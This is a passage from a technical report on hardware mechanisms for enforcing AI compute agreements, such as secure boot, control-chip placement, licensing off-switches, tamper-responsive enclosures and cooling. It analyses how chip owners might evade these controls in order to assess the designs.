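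Open designs have limits too. Published source code doesn't prove that a factory built the same circuit. OpenTitan also lets a chip's owner install their own keys for the later stages of start-up, so a designer who used it for compliance would have to put the rule in an earlier stage that only the chip's maker can sign. On balance, an open block inside a closed accelerator looks like the better choice for an international agreement, but a private evaluation may be enough for a company that only has to satisfy its own government.

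### Where secure boot stops helping

A mistake in the boot ROM is permanent in every chip made with it. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch game console. The flaw let anyone with access to the console's USB port run unsigned code before the first signature check, using equipment that cost almost nothing. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw and said that exploiting it required physical access, but every console owner has that access. Later consoles had a corrected chip, but no update could repair the millions already sold. A similar boot ROM flaw was disclosed the following year in iPhones from the 4S to the X.

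A maker should keep the boot ROM small, test it exhaustively before manufacture, and record which production run each chip came from. If a flaw were found later, a regulator could then stop trusting reports from the affected chips, though it would have no way to make them compliant again.

An attacker who obtains a signing key can do comparable damage even if the chip has no flaw. In *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, Schneier relays the security firm Binarly's discovery that secure boot was compromised on more than 200 device models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. In December 2022, someone who worked for several device manufacturers posted the key underlying secure boot on those models to a public code repository. Secure boot still worked as designed, but it would have approved any malware signed with that key.

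An insider can achieve the same result by adding a back door to a release before the company signs it. Makers can reduce both risks by keeping the key in hardware that never releases it and requiring several people to approve each signature. They can also build in a way to revoke keys, as NVIDIA has. On a compliance device, however, revocation usually arrives in an update, and an owner who hopes to use the stolen key has a strong incentive not to install it.

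In the most ordinary failure, the maker itself signs a file that lacks the control, so nobody has to steal anything. A signature proves that the maker approved a file, not that the file contains the control. The maker may have signed a diagnostic version for its repair staff, a version for customers exempt from the rule, or a release in which a programmer accidentally left out the control. NVIDIA made a similar mistake in 2021, when it released a driver that lacked its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Any of these files will pass the signature check on every chip that trusts the maker's key.

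Version counters only partly solve this, because the unwanted file may be the newest. They can also prevent honest owners from undoing a faulty update. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that systems using its Secure AI features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. The same page lists an older release, 1.6.0, that could make a GPU lose its connection to the server during start-up. If a new release had a similar fault, an owner who couldn't return to an earlier version would have to wait for the next one.

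A better precaution is to sign exempt and diagnostic firmware with separate keys that ordinary chips do not accept, or to make each such file valid on only one specific chip. The maker should also check that every release contains the control before signing it. Even then, fault injection can make a chip that lacks protection against it accept an invalid signature.

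## Placing the control where it cannot simply be taken out

Secure boot determines which code a control chip runs, but it doesn't make the accelerator depend on that chip. If the accelerator works equally well without it, the owner can remove the chip without altering its firmware.

Suppose a control chip on a server board counts an accelerator's computations and reports the total to a regulator. The owner could unplug the chip and keep using the accelerator. If the board won't start with an empty socket, the owner could fit a substitute that gives the board the required responses. The owner could also leave the genuine chip in place and feed it readings from an idle machine. The chip would then work correctly but sign a false total. None of these attacks requires forging the maker's signature, and false readings may leave no mark on the chip.

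A designer can keep an owner from simply removing the control only by making the device depend on work that nothing else can do. A signal meaning "licensed" is not enough, because an owner who can reach the wire can supply the same signal. One way to judge a design is to ask what would stop working if the control chip were removed from the board, and whether the owner could get that function elsewhere.

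It is harder to keep a control from being removed in drones and robots than in a data centre. In a data centre the accelerator is the valuable part, so an owner gains nothing by discarding it along with its control. A drone's owner wants the drone, and may be able to replace the whole computing module with an unrestricted one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider putting control processors in military systems such as drones to prove what limits their AI has. They call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can swap the chip out when a conflict starts. The designer could make the motor controllers work only with the original module, but the owner can replace the controllers too.

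### Why withheld data makes a weak lock

An accelerator can't run without its firmware or certain settings that its maker has tuned. The maker could encrypt this data and store the key in the control, so that only the control could unlock it.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a version that uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit or material whose random manufacturing differences produce a key when measured. In this version, the material is the enclosure around the chip. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements and destroys the key, so the accelerator can no longer decrypt its firmware.

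Every accelerator of the same model uses the same firmware, so an attacker needs only one decrypted copy. Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the chipmaker could leak it. The attacker could use that copy on every device they have opened. Encrypting the file differently for each chip wouldn't help, because all the versions decrypt to the same thing. Checking the maker's signature wouldn't help either, because the leaked file is genuine. If the settings themselves differed from chip to chip, a leak would affect only one device, but an owner who also obtained the tuning procedure could work them out again.

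A control that relies on keeping a file secret fails once the file leaks. This favours controls that perform a function the device needs every time it runs, such as carrying the accelerator's data or doing part of its arithmetic.

### Five places to put it

FlexHEG is the most detailed proposal for a control of this kind. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the design, which builds on a concept by David Dalrymple. Its control chip, called the "guarantee processor", would share a tamper-responsive enclosure with one or more accelerators and their memory. It would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, read the data going in and out, and sign statements about that data. It could also enforce rules that the owner commits to. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the accelerator if the owner hasn't installed a firmware update for, say,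 three months.

Petrie and Aarne discuss several places to put this processor. The table compares four of them with the scattered circuits of Petrie's off-switch. The times are counted from the start of serious work and assume that the companies involved cooperate.

| Placement | What it can observe | How the owner could separate it | Performance cost | How soon it could ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
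| Plug-in management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Easily, because it is a replaceable card | Very little | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | By fitting an ordinary card, unless something prevents it | About 0.5% to encrypt the traffic | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Interlock on the data path | All data and instructions entering or leaving | By breaching the enclosure and building another path | About 3% to 11% for encryption, with delays unmeasured | 2 to 4 years as a network card, longer inside the accelerator |
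| Processor on the accelerator die | The chip's internal state | By altering the chip or defeating its secure boot | Not measured | Within a year as firmware for licensing, 1 to 4 years as a new circuit |
| Logic spread across the die | Only the operations that each circuit controls | By bypassing thousands of circuits | About 0.5% of chip area, with speed unmeasured | 1 to 4 years for new designs |

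The management module is a card that monitors and secures a server. Data centres can already replace it without replacing the motherboard, so a flexHEG version would be comparatively easy to install, but also just as easy for an owner to remove. The accelerator's data doesn't pass through the module, which makes the module's readings easier to fake. The module might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify the data on its way to the module. In early 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory directly.

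A network card connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The fastest now carry 800 gigabits a second, and many have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers, and fits them in NVIDIA racks. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the most promising component for an outside team to modify. But an owner can replace a compliance card with an ordinary one, just as Amazon replaces NVIDIA's card. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to work only with the compliance card, or the enclosure would have to keep the owner away from the slot.

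A network card also carries only part of the traffic. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. An owner whose job fits in one rack could do without the cards for most purposes, but a company training a leading model across a thousand racks would need them.

A processor on the accelerator die, the piece of silicon that holds the main circuits, is much harder to remove. Its signals never leave the chip, so the owner can't intercept them on the board. The same manufacturing step produces the accelerator and the control, so a smuggler can't divert accelerators from the factory before the control is fitted. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors each, and at least one of them has full access to the GPU's memory controllers. New firmware could turn one of these processors into a control without new hardware, but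 outsiders would struggle to check what it did on a closed chip.

New circuits take longer to come into wide use than to design. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding them to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. The previous generation would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fitting a control to existing machines avoids most of that wait. The flexHEG design goals include large-scale deployment by 2027, which looks unrealistic because nobody had fabricated the design as of April 2026.

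### What an interlock can see and what it costs

An interlock is a control that forms the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. It could be a block on the die, a small chip beside it, part of the memory or a separate relay. Its main attraction is that a regulator can control what reaches the accelerator without having to trust or even understand the accelerator itself.

Encryption makes the accelerator depend on the interlock. Each interlock encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to the interlocks of approved accelerators. This can enforce a limit on cluster size, since an accelerator outside the group can't read the data. If an owner bypassed one interlock, its accelerator could not join the others, but bypassing all of them would let the owner connect the accelerators directly, so the design still relies on its enclosure.

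Interlocks could also count the computation behind a trained model, but they would have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data, send the whole list with each transfer, and keep the higher count wherever two lists disagree. For a million accelerators, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

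An owner could still try to evade the limit on computation by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for incoming data, or that the interlock accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, an owner would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. The scheme also needs an accurate count of operations from each accelerator. If that count comes from the chip's existing performance counters, it is as vulnerable to a determined owner as they are.

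The cost depends on how close the interlock is to the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations, and compare this with the 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations an H100 can perform each second:

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the wider network | 128 billion | About 0.5% |
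| NVLink between GPUs | 900 billion | About 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better. They also leave out the delay from passing everything through another processor. Ansari points out that nobody has published an answer to that question, and that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. If it breaks, an honest owner loses the accelerator, and if an attacker defeats it, no other control remains.

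The two sides of an agreement would also have to trust the same processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose an alternative for whole data centres. Taps on every data-carrying wire that leaves the cluster would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. The taps rely on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre. A small team of engineers might be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. The system could expose a hidden training run but couldn't stop one, and it would provide no information about an accelerator taken out of the building.

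### Licences that run out

A control that can stop an accelerator needs a rule for when to stop it. Under the offline licensing that Petrie proposed for existing chips, the accelerator halts when its licence runs out.

Each licence contains a chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and the regulator signs all three. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the identity is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible (not negative, for example) and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If all four checks pass, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down with every clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

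None of this requires an internet connection. An owner could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and load the licences by hand, which suits data centres that keep their machines offline. Clock cycles are a crude measure, but every AI chip can count them and they roughly track time in use. The chip doesn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing, so a licence permits any kind of work until it runs out.

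Owners could save licences for later. If a regulator issued a year's worth of weekly licences and then stopped, an owner who had used none of them could keep running the chip for another year. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation report showing that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and run only once the regulator has signed that number. Owners couldn't stockpile licences because the numbers wouldn't exist yet, but a restarted chip could sit idle all weekend if the regulator's office was closed.

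The greater weakness is that the scheme depends on one meter, one comparison and one means of halting. An attacker might falsify the meter, use the chip in ways that avoid the comparison, or disable the halt. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. He offers no general defence for the halt, because it would depend on the chip. He accepts that the firmware version is open to physical attack, but expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a less optimistic assessment, in which operating licences would probably need chips hardened during manufacture.

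A chip with an expired licence could also slow down instead of halting. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. An honest owner could still load a new licence and perhaps save some work, while an evader would need 100 chips to do the work of one licensed chip.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* how circuits on the die could do this more selectively. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, running the main calculations of language models. Cutting its shared cache, a store of recently used data, to an eighth of its normal size reduced performance by 80% when the model was reading a prompt but had almost no effect when it was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance mainly during writing, so a control would need both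 methods to slow both stages. The added circuits would be tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells.

An 80% cut is a weak penalty for a large evader, who could make up for it with five times as many chips. The study offers a useful way to limit an accelerator, but it assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, so it gives no evidence that the limit would hold against an owner with the laboratory equipment to alter them.

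### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's 2025 off-switch is meant to remove the single point of failure in his earlier design. Each of its thousands of "security blocks" does a small part of the accelerator's ordinary work. One might add numbers, and another might route data packets. An attacker who cut out a block would also remove the function it performs, and the chip's results would be wrong.

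Each block also does its own licensing. It generates a random number, which the chip passes to the owner, who sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops doing its share of the work. The circuits carrying messages between the blocks and the authority need little protection, because each block relies on nothing outside itself.

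The blocks are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the other parts bring each block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Redundancy on this scale appears to make the attacker's task almost impossible if each bypass attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who can bypass any one block with probability 0.99 would bypass all 10,000 with probability 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. To have an even chance of defeating one chip, the attacker would have to succeed 99.993% of the time at each block.

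That result applies to an attacker who must beat every block, but beating only some of them may be enough. Chipmakers often switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip, and an attacker might similarly use only the cores in which every block was beaten. If the 10,000 blocks were spread evenly over 100 cores that could work separately, the chance of beating all 100 blocks in a given core would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. The attacker would have about 37 usable cores, provided the parts of the chip that those cores share also worked. A designer should therefore put many of the blocks on routes that every core needs. Petrie recommends checking the chip's layout to confirm that every path passes through several blocks.

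Independence is an even bigger assumption. If there is a probability *q* that a single flaw defeats all the blocks together, and otherwise each of *n* blocks falls independently with probability *p*, the chance of total failure is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* at 1%, the result is about 1% whether the chip has 1,000 blocks or 10,000, so adding more copies of the same block can't bring it any lower.

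Petrie himself lists several threats of this kind. Anyone who stole the licensing authority's key could satisfy every block at once. A mistake in the standard block's logic would be present in all 10,000 copies. One variant uses a counter to prevent licences from being reused. The counter needs a high-voltage supply to advance, and several blocks would probably share that supply. If it failed, their counters would stop and old licences might work again. The blocks also share the chip's power, so a disturbance could reach many of them at once. Petrie would make a coordinated attack harder by having each block run its check at a random time.

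He mainly proposes mixing several designs on the same chip. Some blocks would use different signature methods, some would work without a random number generator, and some would use no cryptography at all, only a long list of secret bits shared with the authority. This variety would protect the chip far better than extra copies of the same design. If a chip had five designs with 2,000 blocks each and an attacker completely defeated four of the designs, 2,000 blocks would remain. Even with an independent 99% chance of bypassing each one, the attacker would have about a 2 in a billion chance of bypassing them all. But if the licensing authority kept the keys for all five designs in the same vault, a single failure could again defeat every block.

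Variety also strengthens Ansari's objection that 40,000 transistors per block leave little room for defences. The variants that store secrets need calculations that always take the same time. They also need masking, which mixes random numbers into a calculation to disguise its power use.

The objection probably limits the number of blocks more than it undermines the idea. If proper defences made each block ten times larger, 10,000 of them would occupy 5% of an H100, which a chipmaker might well refuse. A thousand of the larger blocks would occupy 0.5%. If the defences lowered the chance of bypassing each block from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance of bypassing all 1,000 would be about 2 in 10<sup>46</sup>, roughly a hundredth of the figure for the original 10,000. These figures again assume that the bypasses are independent, and nobody has measured how often an attack on a real block would succeed.

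Using fewer blocks would also reduce the data that has to leave the chip. At 128 bits each, the random numbers from 10,000 blocks come to 160 kilobytes per chip for each round of licensing, or 16 gigabytes for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Petrie, who estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, acknowledges that operators of offline data centres may worry about secrets leaking out this way. Stolen data could be hidden among the random numbers because an inspector couldn't tell the two apart.

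Designers disagree about whether to scatter a control across the chip or concentrate it. O'Gara and colleagues would run monitoring and enforcement on a few trusted components, so that there is less to defend. Ansari likewise prefers a single enclosed processor for international verification, because the designer can put all the defenses around one boundary, whereas scattered blocks are exposed across the chip. A designer could also do both. Petrie lists a secure enclosure among the protections for his scattered blocks, and an attacker would have to get through it before reaching any of them.

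## Building an enclosure that detects and answers intrusion

Every control described so far is weaker if an attacker can probe its wires. An ordinary steel case delays the attacker by only a few minutes. In a tamper-responsive enclosure, drilling or cutting the wall changes an electrical measurement, and a circuit inside reacts before the attacker reaches anything useful.

Banks have used such enclosures for decades in hardware security modules, the sealed computers that hold their keys for card payments. Even the bank's own staff should not be able to read those keys. A compliance device needs much the same protection from its owner, but its enclosure has to hold a far hotter chip and be made in far larger numbers.

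### IBM's sealed coprocessors

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors run from the 4758, introduced in 1997, to the 4770, from 2022. Each is a server card with a processor and memory inside a sealed module. IBM publishes few details of how the modules detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne attribute such secrecy to attackers having more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography. Outsiders know more about the 4765, an intermediate model, because Immler, Obermaier and colleagues had one to examine for *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019).

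The outer layer of the 4765's module is an opaque resin that resists both cutting and solvents (filling a device with resin is called "potting"). Beneath the resin, a flexible plastic envelope made by W. L. Gore wraps the electronics on all sides. Conductive tracks wind back and forth across the envelope on four layers, with no visible gaps. On the most sensitive layer, they are at most 0.3 mm apart. A circuit continuously measures the tracks' resistance, which changes if something cuts a track or connects two of them. The layout differs from one device to the next, so an attacker can't learn one module's layout by opening another.

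Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. The 4765 has an internal sensor that reacts to light. Modules of this type usually also monitor temperature, supply voltage and radiation, because extreme cold can preserve the contents of memory after the power goes off, an abnormal voltage can make a processor skip a check, and X-rays can disturb stored data.

The keys are stored in memory that needs constant power. A battery powers this memory and the monitoring circuit when the server is off. The circuit erases the keys if an alarm goes off.

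Hewlett-Packard's Atalla module used a simpler design. Two covers press against the circuit board, and prying them apart breaks several connections. The tracks in the covers are 1 mm wide and form a single loop. A version of this module reached the same top certification level as IBM's, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate how fine a module's mesh is.

The battery causes much of the trouble with these designs. IBM has to switch on the 4765's monitoring at the factory and keep it on during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration are more likely to set off a false alarm. Makers typically send such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure the module is intact. The 4765 also has an operating range of only 10 °C to 35 °C, which is fine for a server room but too narrow for a drone in winter. Gore had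 discontinued its envelope by 2019, which shows the risk of depending on one specialised supplier.

The enclosures themselves have a good public record. A published attack on the 4758 exploited a software weakness. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the top-rated modules then on sale from IBM and Private Machines. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at a cost per device that outsiders cannot estimate. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence against that view, because few academics can afford to ruin a series of expensive modules and a state laboratory has no reason to publish.

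### Using the cover as the key

Immler and colleagues wanted to remove the battery, so their design stores no key while the device is off. Each time the device starts, a circuit measures the cover and calculates the key from the result. The cover therefore acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF).

The cover is a flexible circuit board 14 cm square. It has two layers of copper tracks, each 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, with a thin sheet of plastic between the layers. Each layer has 16 electrodes, and each of the 256 points where an electrode on one layer crosses one on the other forms a capacitor, which stores a little charge. Manufacturing leaves the copper slightly uneven, so the capacitances vary in ways the factory can't control.

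The circuit measures the differences between neighbouring capacitors, which cancels variations that affect the whole sheet and leaves 128 values. It sorts each value into one of 40 ranges, and the device derives the key from the list of ranges. At the factory, the device encrypts its secrets with this key and then discards the key. If the cover is undamaged, the device derives the same key at the next start and decrypts the secrets.

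The smallest hole that the cover is sure to detect is 0.3 mm across, the width of two tracks and the gap between them. A hole this size cuts at least one electrode on each layer wherever the attacker drills. Each electrode contributes to many values, and the researchers calculated that a single hole would change at least 23 of the 128. They conservatively estimated each value's unpredictability at 3.46 bits, so an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits to recover the key, or roughly 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities.

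The researchers then drilled several covers and tried to repair some of the damage:

| Intrusion | Values changed | Bits left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 expected, 47 in one test | At least 80 |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | About 62 |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | About 28 |

The last figure comes from multiplying 8 by 3.46. An ordinary computer can quickly search 28 bits, or about 200 million possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could feasibly do the remaining guessing with either repaired cover. But they helped the attacker considerably by doing part of one repair before they assembled the device and by using their knowledge of the cover's actual values in the other. They also doubt that one 0.3 mm hole would be enough to compromise a complete system.

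A separate check detected every hole, including the repaired ones. It compares each capacitor's total value with the average and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 15%. An attacker might disable the circuit that makes this yes-or-no decision, whereas damage to the key doesn't depend on any such decision.

The team also X-rayed a cover in two and three dimensions. The images showed the mesh clearly, even through its copper shield, but the researchers couldn't work out any of the key values from them. Better equipment might reveal more.

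The prototype is less mature than IBM's module. The researchers aimed for protection comparable to one certification level lower, tested the covers without resin, and used the same track layout in every cover. They showed that an ordinary circuit-board factory can make such a cover, and they reported measurements from 115 examples.

### When error correction hides a hole

No two measurements of a cover match exactly. At room temperature, Immler and colleagues found an average error rate of at most 0.1% per value. At that rate, a device that measures 128 values would get at least one wrong in about 12% of starts. The device therefore needs an error-correcting code, extra stored data that lets it recover the right key from a slightly wrong measurement.

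The same code can also correct damage from an attack, so if it corrects too much, an attacker can drill a hole and still get the key. But a code that corrects too little means an honest owner's device fails to start on a hot day.

The margin between the effects of temperature and those of tampering may be small. The 2019 study tested three covers from −20 °C to 60 °C and typically found fewer than three to five erratic values, compared with eight for the repaired 0.3 mm hole. In one representative group, temperature shifted the values by less than 130 points on the circuit's scale, well within a range about 500 points wide.

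Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, analysed temperature data from the same work and found larger shifts. Most values stayed within 700 points of their original levels, but one moved by 1,500 at 60 °C. Heat alone could therefore move some values into a different range, so a code has to account for more than the number of changed values.

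One proposed code is based on the wiretap channel, a model from communications theory in which an eavesdropper receives a message with more noise than the intended receiver does. Here, the intended receiver is the device, which reads an intact cover and has to correct only for noise and temperature. The eavesdropper is an attacker reading a cover that has been drilled. The device mixes random data with its secret so that the code can recover the secret from the cleaner reading, but the noisier reading leaves too much uncertainty to recover it.

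In simulations, this gave a 306-bit secret 100 bits of security, far more than anyone could break by guessing. The code improves on one that treats all errors alike, but it still needs testing on sealed devices under attack. It also assumes holes about 0.25 to 0.3 mm wide. Lasers can make narrower holes, and Garb and colleagues rely on a thick casing and resin to stop tools from reaching the components through them.

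Petrie and Aarne raise a different problem. A PUF hides its key from someone who scans a switched-off device, but the key passes through wires and temporary storage when the device calculates it. An attacker who could observe those circuits could copy the key, so the designer has to put them where nobody can reach them without first damaging the cover.

### With a battery or without one

Active sensing can respond to an intrusion in about a millisecond, whereas Petrie and Aarne warn that a PUF may need seconds to generate its key. In the 2019 prototype, measurement alone took less than a second. One pass over the cover took 38 milliseconds, and the ten passes averaged at start-up took 384. The researchers estimated that a circuit making more measurements at once could finish a pass in under 5 milliseconds.

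Even this would be a poor way to catch someone drilling into a running machine, because the keys are already in memory. Immler and colleagues therefore also use the same mesh for active sensing whenever the device has power. The circuit repeatedly checks for broken tracks and for values that change too far or too fast, and erases the working keys if it detects either.

Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that a circuit that must run for years on a battery can make only crude measurements. The prototype's power use supports this, since it draws about 0.6 watts, which would drain a typical coin cell in around an hour. Obermaier and Immler also helped design the battery-free alternative, so they are not neutral, but their practical complaints about weight, storage and shipping match the instructions that come with commercial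 modules.

A compliance device needs a battery if it has to keep the owner from using the accelerator without the control, but not if it only has to protect a key. A PUF cover can protect the key while the device sits unpowered in a crate, because the key doesn't exist until somebody switches the device on. However, the owner could open the unpowered device, take out a working accelerator and discard the rest. To prevent that, the device needs stored energy to disable the accelerator while unplugged.

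An owner could also leave the device on a shelf until the battery died. To prevent this, the device would have to disable the accelerator before the charge ran too low, which would also ruin a spare that an honest company had stored too long. A PUF cover has no such deadline, so a designer could combine the two, using a PUF to protect the keys indefinitely and a battery to protect against reuse for a stated number of years.

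### Sensing the interior by radio

A mesh has to fit the object it protects, which is difficult with a server full of cables and fans. *Enclosure-PUF*, which Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte presented at a German hacker conference in December 2018, describes a way to protect a whole computer with radio waves. A transmitter sends waves through the case, where they reflect off every surface before reaching a receiver. The received pattern depends on the shape and position of everything inside, so opening the case or inserting a tool changes it.

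The method works with off-the-shelf computers and is easy to retrofit. In a demonstration, it protected a secret without a separate circuit for detecting attacks or erasing data.

Radio sensing could suit a server tray or rack, where a mesh would have to cover several square metres. But moving fans, shifting cables and technicians replacing parts could change the pattern too. Petrie and Aarne also note that the detection tests on one radio prototype used only metal probes. Until someone tests radio sensing with other materials in a working server, it is more convincing as an addition to a mesh than as a replacement.

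### What the alarm should do

Erasing keys is the traditional response to intrusion, and it protects secrets well. If a bank's module is stolen, the bank can be confident that the thief has no keys. But an accelerator doesn't need a key to multiply numbers, so erasing its keys prevents later use only if the chip is built to require them. Even then, an attacker may get around the requirement with a single leaked file, as described in the earlier discussion of encrypted firmware.

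Petrie and Aarne list several ways to disable the accelerator permanently. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes for good when a high voltage reaches it. A designer could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip and make the chip work only when a particular pattern of them is closed. An alarm would then change the pattern by closing more. Capacitors charged during normal operation could instead release an excessive voltage into critical circuits. A more experimental idea is to put nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat, on the chip's surface.

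| Response | Protects secrets | Prevents later use | Suits existing accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | Yes | Only if the accelerator can't run without them | Yes, in an added module |
| Blow a fuse that firmware checks | No | Only while that firmware is in control | Only if the chip has a spare fuse |
| Set antifuses throughout the chip | Not by itself | Yes | No, because they must be part of the chip's design |
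| Release an excessive voltage | Not reliably | Yes, if it destroys essential circuits | Yes |
| Burn the chip with nanothermite | Not reliably | Yes, if it destroys essential circuits | Unproven |

The destructive responses don't reliably protect secrets because a key may survive in a part of the device the damage didn't reach. A compliance device that holds keys and must also prevent later use of the accelerator should erase the keys at once and then disable the accelerator.

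The link between sensor and response is an obvious target, because if a single wire carries the alarm, cutting it defeats every sensor behind it. In the design by Immler and colleagues, the measuring circuit sends the protected computer a constantly changing "heartbeat" signal, and the computer erases its secrets if the signal stops. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently.

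In a vehicle, the response also has to be safe. A data-centre accelerator can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but a module that disables itself in flight may bring down the drone. A designer could let the machine land or stop first, but this would give the attacker until then to interfere. A reasonable design would erase the keys immediately, since a drone can usually fly without them, and disable the module only when the motors are off.

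### Getting the heat out

NVIDIA's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, far more than a payment module, and all of it has to cross the enclosure's boundary.

Petrie and Aarne consider putting that boundary either in a thin layer between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, or around both. A thin layer would have to conduct heat extremely well, which existing covers don't. The 2019 prototype contains about 0.13 mm of plastic in total. If the B200's silicon covers about 1,600 square millimetres and the plastic conducts heat like ordinary plastic film, pushing 1,200 watts through it would take a temperature difference of nearly 500 °C. This is a rough calculation, and the prototype's designers never meant it for this purpose, but small adjustments wouldn't be enough, so a layer between chip and cooler would need different materials.

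If the boundary also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the boundary. Removing 1,200 watts from one chip with a 10 °C rise in water temperature takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute, so 72 such chips need about 120 litres a minute. Pipes that can carry this flow are much wider than the 0.3 mm hole that a fine mesh is meant to detect.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio to check the foam's shape. A similar barrier might work in a coolant pipe. They also propose a sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure, which would pass its heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger in the wall, so the wall would need no opening for coolant. This looks like the most secure option, but the inner loop would normally need a pump, which nobody could repair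 without opening the enclosure.

These designs are still proposals. Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which tests part of the monitoring but not the enclosure. Modules for drones and robots are easier to enclose because many draw only tens of watts and can lose that heat through a metal case.

### Enclosing a chip, a tray or a rack

Accelerators fail, but if a technician can open an enclosure to repair them, an attacker may also be able to open it. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a sealed enclosure. This favours small enclosures, because a broken part then wastes less of the working equipment sealed in with it.

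Large enclosures are quicker to design, since they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. One that matched a standard server rack could hold several generations of accelerators. But an attacker who got into it would have access to everything inside.

The table illustrates the trade-off with made-up figures. Each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, and opening an enclosure of any size costs an attacker $100,000. The tray and rack sizes match NVIDIA's NVL72.

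| | One accelerator | Tray of 4 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 5% | 19% | 98% |
| Attack cost per accelerator | $100,000 | $25,000 | About $1,400 |
| Links that need encryption | All links leaving the accelerator | Links leaving the tray | Links leaving the rack |

If a freed accelerator is worth $10,000 to its owner, as in the earlier cost example, only the rack is worth attacking. A rack would need a much stronger enclosure than a single accelerator to give the same protection, and its larger surface leaves more room for mistakes.

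The owner of a sealed rack could accept some failures and buy spare capacity, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. At a 5% annual failure rate, about 13 of the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack would fail within four years, leaving 59. Petrie and Aarne expect this approach to work better in the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

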